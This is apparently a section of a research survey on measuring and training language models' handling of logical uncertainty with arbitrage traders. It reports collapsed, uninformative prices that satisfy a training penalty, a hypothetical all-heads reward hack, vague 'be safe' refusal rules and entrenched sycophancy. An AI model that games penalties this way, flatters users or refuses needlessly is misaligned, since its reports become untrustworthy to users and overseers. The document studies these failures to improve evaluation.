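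A benchmark that a system can solve almost completely no longer tests how the system handles logical uncertainty. The system can work out nearly every answer, so its prices should be close to $0 or $1, and one or two errors are too few to estimate calibration. The system's lead over the reference prover is also meaningless if the prover settles each theorem as soon as the system has read it.

Open conjectures stay usable for longer, but once people or models resolve them, the proofs may enter the training data of later models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 conjectures for which nobody knew a proof in August 2026. Both this benchmark and *OEIS Open* suggest dropping the conjectures resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest. That keeps the comparison fair, but the set becomes smaller and harder each time. Claude Opus 4.8 alone resolved 147 of the 492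 conjectures in *OEIS Open*, leaving 345 on which it had failed.

New conjectures can replace the old ones. The dataset that Jenne and colleagues used collects conjectures from recent papers and adds more every week. But the conjectures may vary in difficulty from week to week, so a change in the average probability the model assigns could come from the conjectures or from the model.

With a generated family, the tester can control the difficulty. In the repeated-squaring claims, doubling $t$ doubles the work for the system and adds almost nothing for the tester. A generated family is also closer to logical induction than a fixed set is, because $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ is the probability assigned to the $n$th claim on day $n$, so the reasoner has had more time by the time it reaches later claims. The tester can double $t$ and the system's computing time together, and check whether the probability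 still settles at the right frequency.

For a related reason, *NanoProof* gives less weight during training to theorems that the prover has repeatedly proved and to those it has never proved, so most attempts go to theorems near the limit of its ability. If a benchmark did this while the system was setting prices, it would again be selecting claims by their results. The tester should therefore fix the difficulty levels in advance and report results for each level separately.

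Testing with larger numbers no longer measures learning once a system has learned the pattern itself. A model that knows which remainders squares leave on division by 7 will assign those claims probability 1 no matter how long the programs run. Its lead then rises by one with every doubling of the running time, though it has learned nothing new. The tester therefore needs new patterns as well as longer programs.

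### What a rising curve can't settle

Suppose a system's average price for a family of theorems rises over ten levels of difficulty, from 50 cents to about 84. It would be natural to conclude that the price is on its way to a dollar. But the formulas

$$1-\frac{0.5}{n^{0.5}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95-\frac{0.45}{n^{0.6}}$$

differ by less than 0.7 cents at every one of these levels. Prices that follow $1-0.5/n^{0.5}$ tend to a dollar, as provability induction requires. Prices that follow $0.95-0.45/n^{0.6}$ never reach 95 cents, so a trader could buy one theorem at a time, wait for the proof and gain more than 5 cents each time, without limit.

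More levels would eventually separate the two curves, but even at level 100 they are less than 3 cents apart. If each level doubles the running time of the programs, level 100 takes $2^{90}$ times as long as level 10. Even if the tester could measure up to level 100, another pair of formulas would agree up to that level and separate later. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the tester can't use it to determine which levels would be enough.

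## Training a model against its traders

A developer who can compute a trader's profit against a model can also train the model to reduce that profit. After this training, a low profit is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because the model can lower the profit in ways that involve no reasoning.

Most of the evidence comes from Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint from September 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy wrote down the success criteria before each experiment but kept them in a project folder rather than an outside registry, so nobody else can confirm when they were written.

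### Imitating authors who disagree

According to one theorem in the preprint, a model can contradict itself because it has learned to predict its training text perfectly. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the text. Author 1 always asserts $\phi$ and author 2 always denies it. Author 1 writes in a first style with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise in a second style, while author 2 has the opposite habit. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the style indicates the author. In the first style, the best possible predictor gives $\phi$ the probability

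$$P(\text{author 1}\mid\text{style 1})=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{2}}{\frac12\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{2}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{2}}=\frac{1+\rho}{2},$$

and in the second style it gives $(1-\rho)/2$. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the same claim costs 70 cents in one style and 30 in the other. A trader that buys at 30 and sells at 70 keeps 40 cents whether or not the claim is true, or 20 cents per share traded.

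More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because these are already the best predictions. Within each style, the prices of $\phi$ and its negation add up to a dollar. The usual training loss scores each prediction in its own context and never compares the two styles.

Dragonevskiy accepts that a good text predictor should use style, because style is evidence about the author. But a person's choice to ask a question in English instead of Russian is no evidence about the claim, and the trader profits either way.

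That answer works if the two prompts mean the same thing. A question about dragons may mean one thing in a fantasy novel and another in a biology exam, so the tester has to decide which rewordings preserve the meaning. The theorem also doesn't determine what the single price should be. If author 1 is usually right, a good reasoner would set a high price in both styles, but 50 cents in both would stop the trader just as well.

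### Measurements before training

Dragonevskiy first tested three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (learned weights), and another small open model, SmolLM3-3B. The test had 600 groups of related claims, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and others about fictional things. Dragonevskiy posed the claims as yes-or-no questions in Russian, true-or-false questions in English and numbered choices in Russian. Each price was calculated from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

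The registered measure was the median guaranteed profit per unit staked across the main kinds of group. The project would stop if this was below 0.05 for every model. It was, so by the registered standard these models were too coherent for training against traders to be worthwhile. Dragonevskiy accepted that result, but then looked at where the remaining profits were and registered new experiments. The last two columns of the table come from this later analysis of bets between the Russian yes-or-no format and the English one.

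| Model | Registered median profit | Average profit between formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

An average profit of 0.15 means the two prices for one claim were about 30 cents apart, since the trader buys one share and sells another. The registered median did not reflect this because it covered only bets within one format, and most of those earned little.

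The theorem predicts contradictions between contexts, but these figures support that prediction only weakly. The two formats differ in language as well as in the form of the answer, so a model that understands Russian less well could produce the same gap without having learned from authors who disagree.

Some apparent contradictions came from errors in reading the prices. In one format, a Cyrillic letter that labelled an option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the first run. Another error came from a template for models that reason before answering, which filled the token position meant for the answer. Answers in the numbered format barely correlated with those in the other two formats and flipped when an irrelevant preamble came first.

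A filter was supposed to catch such faults by excluding groups in which recognised answers received less than half the probability, but it missed all three. Bets between formats exposed them, because a reversed answer in one format gives the trader a very large profit, so these bets are a good check on the elicitation. But since a faulty readout can look like a contradiction in the model, a tester has to rule one out before blaming the model, and especially before training it to remove the contradiction.

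### Empty and arbitrary coherence

The first training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A control version learned only to answer factual questions. A second version trained on the same questions but also paid a penalty equal to the profit of the best trader limited to two prices. For a claim and its negation, and for one claim in two formats, that profit is

$$\frac{|p(\phi)+p(\text{not }\phi)-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|p_{\text{Russian}}(\phi)-p_{\text{English}}(\phi)|}{2}.$$

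On claims outside the training data, the median profit from negation, averaged over four runs, fell from 0.237 to 0.003. In the control it rose to 0.331, so ordinary training on facts made this kind of incoherence worse.

The four runs differed only in their random starting conditions, but their results varied widely. The best run answered 97.5% of questions about chains of comparisons correctly, matching the control. Two others did no better than guessing on these questions. Some of the collapsed prices were near 50 cents, while others were near 0 or a dollar and were consistent with each other but had little relation to the truth.

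Neither penalty can prevent this. Replacing every price $p$ with $1-p$ leaves both penalties unchanged, so a model that is wrong about everything is penalized no more than one that is right about everything. Both penalties are zero when every price is 50 cents. The factual questions were supposed to keep the prices informative, but they failed to do so in half of the runs.

A logical inductor can't keep every price at 50 cents, because some of its traders would buy theorems and profit once the proofs arrive. The traders in this experiment have access to prices but not answers. Training against them can make a model's prices consistent, but making those prices accurate requires something else.

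In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy supplied that connection with a calibration term,

$$\mu\,(p-t)^2,$$

where $t$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and the weight $\mu$ was 0.5. A price of 50 cents now costs 0.125 on each claim with a known answer, and a confident mistake costs up to 0.5. Claims about fictional things had no answer, so the term didn't apply to them. The main version also gave the trader's profit a weight of 0.3 instead of 1.

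This time the results met all the registered criteria. The median negation profit was 0.0015, and the model was slightly more accurate on facts than the control. Eight of the ten main runs remained stable, exactly the number the registration required. Four additional runs used the original weight of 1 and also avoided the earlier collapse, so the lower weight alone doesn't explain the improvement.

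In another change to the procedure, Dragonevskiy scored the model every 200 steps on accuracy and on its losses to the two kinds of trader, and kept the best version from each run. If a run later collapsed, this selection could keep a good version from before the collapse. The traders' final profits are low partly because the selection favored versions with low profits, although the control went through the same selection.

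The calibration term makes the method harder to apply because it requires questions with known answers. A guaranteed profit can be computed without those answers, but in this experiment they were needed to keep the coherent prices informative.

### A trader that learns which bets to place

The exact trader is given the relations between claims, but in ordinary text someone has to find them first, so Dragonevskiy tried replacing the exact trader with a small neural network. The network divided one unit of stake among eight bets, four genuine and four decoys. A decoy might pair a claim with the negation of an unrelated one, so that no combination of trades could guarantee a profit. The network's inputs were the prices and surface features, such as negation words and overlap in wording, with no labels to separate genuine bets from decoys.

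The two networks trained against each other, the trader to increase its profit and the model to reduce that profit. By the end, the trader put about 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about half. The model became as coherent as it had with the exact trader, but it was less accurate on chains of comparisons.

This is a modest test of discovery because the network chose from eight prepared bets, and the unrelated claims in a decoy probably share fewer words than the claims in a genuine pair. Finding a contradiction between two distant paragraphs of a proof would be much harder, and the experiments didn't attempt anything like it.

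A later experiment separated the trader's effect from the calibration term's by training a version with the calibration term alone. The table compares this version with the other versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Negation profit (median) | Profit between formats (mean) | Accuracy on facts | Accuracy on chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
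| Facts and exact trader | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 | not reported | not reported |
| Facts, calibration term and exact trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |
| Learned trader in place of the exact one | 0.000 | 0.041 | 84% | 74% |

The calibration term alone cut the negation profit by a factor of 2.4, from 0.282 to 0.118. This is unsurprising, because the term pulls the probability of a claim towards $t$ and that of its negation towards $1-t$, which sum to 1. Adding the trader cut the profit by a further factor of about 80. Between formats, the calibration term gave no improvement, so the improvement there came from the trader.

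Moving an untrained model's prices to the nearest coherent list takes much less computation than training. When Dragonevskiy tried this, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on groups with negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on groups with rewordings. The fall is compatible with the theorem that the move reduces the total squared error, because accuracy here is the share of prices on the correct side of 50 cents. Suppose a true claim is priced at 55 cents in one wording and 35 in another. Changing both prices to 45 cents reduces the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but puts both on the wrong side.

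### Near-total confidence at 7 billion parameters

The same recipe only partly worked on Qwen2.5-7B. The negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, but the profit between formats fell by a factor of only 1.9, just short of the registered factor of 2. One of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly failed the stability test. In a small follow-up, either halving the weight on the trader's profit or raising the weight on the calibration term prevented the collapse. This result is promising but tentative, because each setting had only two runs.

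The more important finding concerns the same model before any training. Dragonevskiy went back to the first set of measurements and computed the *informativeness* of each price,

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The informativeness of a price is 0 at 50 cents, 0.53 at 10 or 90 cents, and 1 at 0 or a dollar. It was close to 1 for almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's prices. The 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the kind of group. An informativeness of 0.70 corresponds to about 95% confidence, so at least nine-tenths of the prices were that extreme or more.

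The model with the near-zero registered profit was therefore almost completely confident about nearly everything. When a model prices a claim at a dollar and its negation at 0, a trader can't exploit those two prices, even if the model has no reason for its confidence. This is a serious failure for questions about logical uncertainty, because a reasoner that can't yet settle a claim should usually price it somewhere in the middle, and a model that never uses middle prices can't express that uncertainty.

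High confidence is reasonable for the capital of a well-known country, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the model was overconfident. The results for separate topics are stronger evidence, because the model was nearly certain of incompatible answers on the topics it seems to have known least about. On capitals, the 7-billion-parameter model gave traders a median profit of zero. When it compared the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, the median profit was 0.43 from negations and 0.48 from rewordings, close to the maximum of 0.5. A profit of 0.43 means that the prices of a claim and its negation add up to about 86 cents more or less than a dollar, or that the prices of two wordings of one claim are about 86 cents apart.

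SmolLM3-3B was more sensible, with greater confidence where it could know the answer. Its informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher for real claims than for fictional ones. Dragonevskiy suspects that the Qwen models are overconfident because of how their developer trained them to follow instructions, not because of scale itself. The tables for the trained models don't include informativeness, so the drop in negation profit to zero at 7 billion parameters could reflect better-organised uncertainty or just more certainty.

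### Other kinds of consistency training

*Revealed Rationality* proposes using the profit from the full linear program as a training penalty, which would catch contradictions among any number of the listed claims. Andrews reports no training experiments, but suggests that a second model could generate new problems aimed at the trained model's weaknesses. Andrews also suggests counting contradictions between paraphrases as violations. The paper calls coherence "not a standalone objective", since a coherent model's probabilities can still be arbitrary.

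Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly for training on relations between answers. For example, an answer shouldn't change with the user's opinion if the question stays the same. They also expect a model trained only for consistency to collapse, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they propose keeping the usual rewards for useful answers alongside the consistency term.

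The same problem appeared in *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to describe their own behaviour accurately. In one experiment, a model learned to write out flips of named coins, each with its own bias, and then had to state those biases. The reward for a stated bias $q$ was the log-probability of the model's own flips under $q$. If 80% of the flips are heads, stating 80% scores an average of −0.50 per flip and stating 50% scores −0.69, so the uninformative answer scores lower.

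For coins not used in the consistency training, the match between stated biases and flips rose from an $R^2$ of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling another model the true biases of the training coins gave about the same result. The consistency training changed only what the model said about its coins. If it could also have changed the flips, the model could have earned the maximum reward of 0 by writing only heads and stating a bias of 100%.

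In their second experiment, Pres and colleagues had models state rules for which requests they would refuse. The models tended to settle on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. The researchers countered this by requiring the rule to specify what the model would and wouldn't write, by using a jury of language models with different ethical views, and by penalising needless refusals. Training the rules alone then made them far more useful for prediction. When an outside model used the rules to write requests that should be refused, the share refused rose from 36% to 92%.

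Training can make a model easier to predict from its stated rule without making its answers more acceptable. One request asked for signs that university applicants from minority backgrounds might struggle with "traditional values". The original model agreed to help, despite its stated rule against promoting discrimination. The trained model also agreed, but its stated rule now banned things like recipes for illegal explosives, and every juror judged its answer consistent with that rule.

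Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model's faults are already consistent. They gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training reduced broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples in 72% of runs, but reduced sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, in only 25%. They explain that agreeing with the user is a stable habit that survives rewording, while some other faults vary from one answer to the next.

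These methods compare answers or internal activations and don't involve traders, but they also miss a mistake that a model makes in every wording, since a bet between wordings would earn nothing from it. The sycophancy results also depend on whether the model has had instruction training. In Llama models, the increase averaged about 20 percentage points before that training and roughly zero after it. Because the direction of the effect varies so much, Africa and Mani recommend repeating safety tests after consistency training.

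### Traders kept out of training

If a trader used in training makes zero profit against the model, that shows the training worked on that trader. Testing whether the model reasons better requires traders that played no part in the training or in the choice of checkpoints. Dragonevskiy's preprint has a few such tests. One tested a new wording on a second family of models, Phi-3.5, replacing the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one for "it is false that".

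| Bets kept out of training | Untrained | Trained on facts only | Trained against traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in a new wording, Phi-3.5 (median) | not reported | 0.126 | 0.0052 |
| Chains of comparisons, Qwen2.5-1.5B (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Two claims and their conjunction, Qwen2.5-1.5B (mean) | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

With the new wording, Phi-3.5's median negation profit was 1/24 of the control's but nearly 700 times its own median of 0.0000076 with the training wording. The result with the training wording therefore greatly overstated how coherent the model had become. That median also doesn't reflect the contradictions that remained with the training wording, where the mean profit was still 0.076. If each of those contradictions yielded the maximum profit of 0.5, about 15% of the pairs would have one.

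The other two rows involve three claims at a time, while the training traders could combine only two. According to the preprint's ladder of trader classes, coherence against one class shouldn't spread to the next. It did spread for chains of comparisons, although the untrained model was already losing less than half a cent on those. For conjunctions, which Dragonevskiy tested before adding the calibration term, the model's result was the same after training as before.

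A stricter test would hold out a whole kind of bet. A developer could train on negations and rewordings, then test on sets of mutually exclusive claims, such as the ten possible values of a digit. Some held-out traders should also bet on answers, because no trader restricted to logical relations can distinguish a well-informed model from its mirror image. If the developer changes the training after seeing a held-out trader's profit, that trader is now part of the training, and the next test needs a new one.

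Every exploitability figure should be reported with informativeness, but higher informativeness isn't always better. The table shows three ways to price the ten claims about a distant digit of pi and their negations, assuming each digit is equally likely.

| Prices for the ten claims | Profit from negations | Average informativeness | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents each | 0 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
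| 50 cents each | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| \$1 for one digit, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |

A trader that bets only on negations can't separate these models. Informativeness does separate them, but the dogmatic model scores highest. The tester therefore needs to know how much confidence the claims justify, which the repeated-squaring benchmark makes possible. On claims the model has time to compute, its informativeness should be close to 1. On claims that take too long to compute and are true 30.1% of the time, the correct price has an informativeness of about 0.12. A model that scores near 1 on both is guessing confidently on the second kind, even if no trader in its training can profit from it.

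Dragonevskiy also proposes letting a model quote two prices, a lower one at which it buys and a higher one at which it sells, so that a wide gap can express ignorance. Nobody could profit from a model that buys at $0 and sells at $1, so this would give the model another way to be coherent but uninformative. To discourage this, the preprint proposes adding traders that bet on claims with known answers and a scoring rule that rewards narrow gaps. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the gap would settle at a width that reflects the model's real uncertainty, but does not prove this or test it on a trained model.
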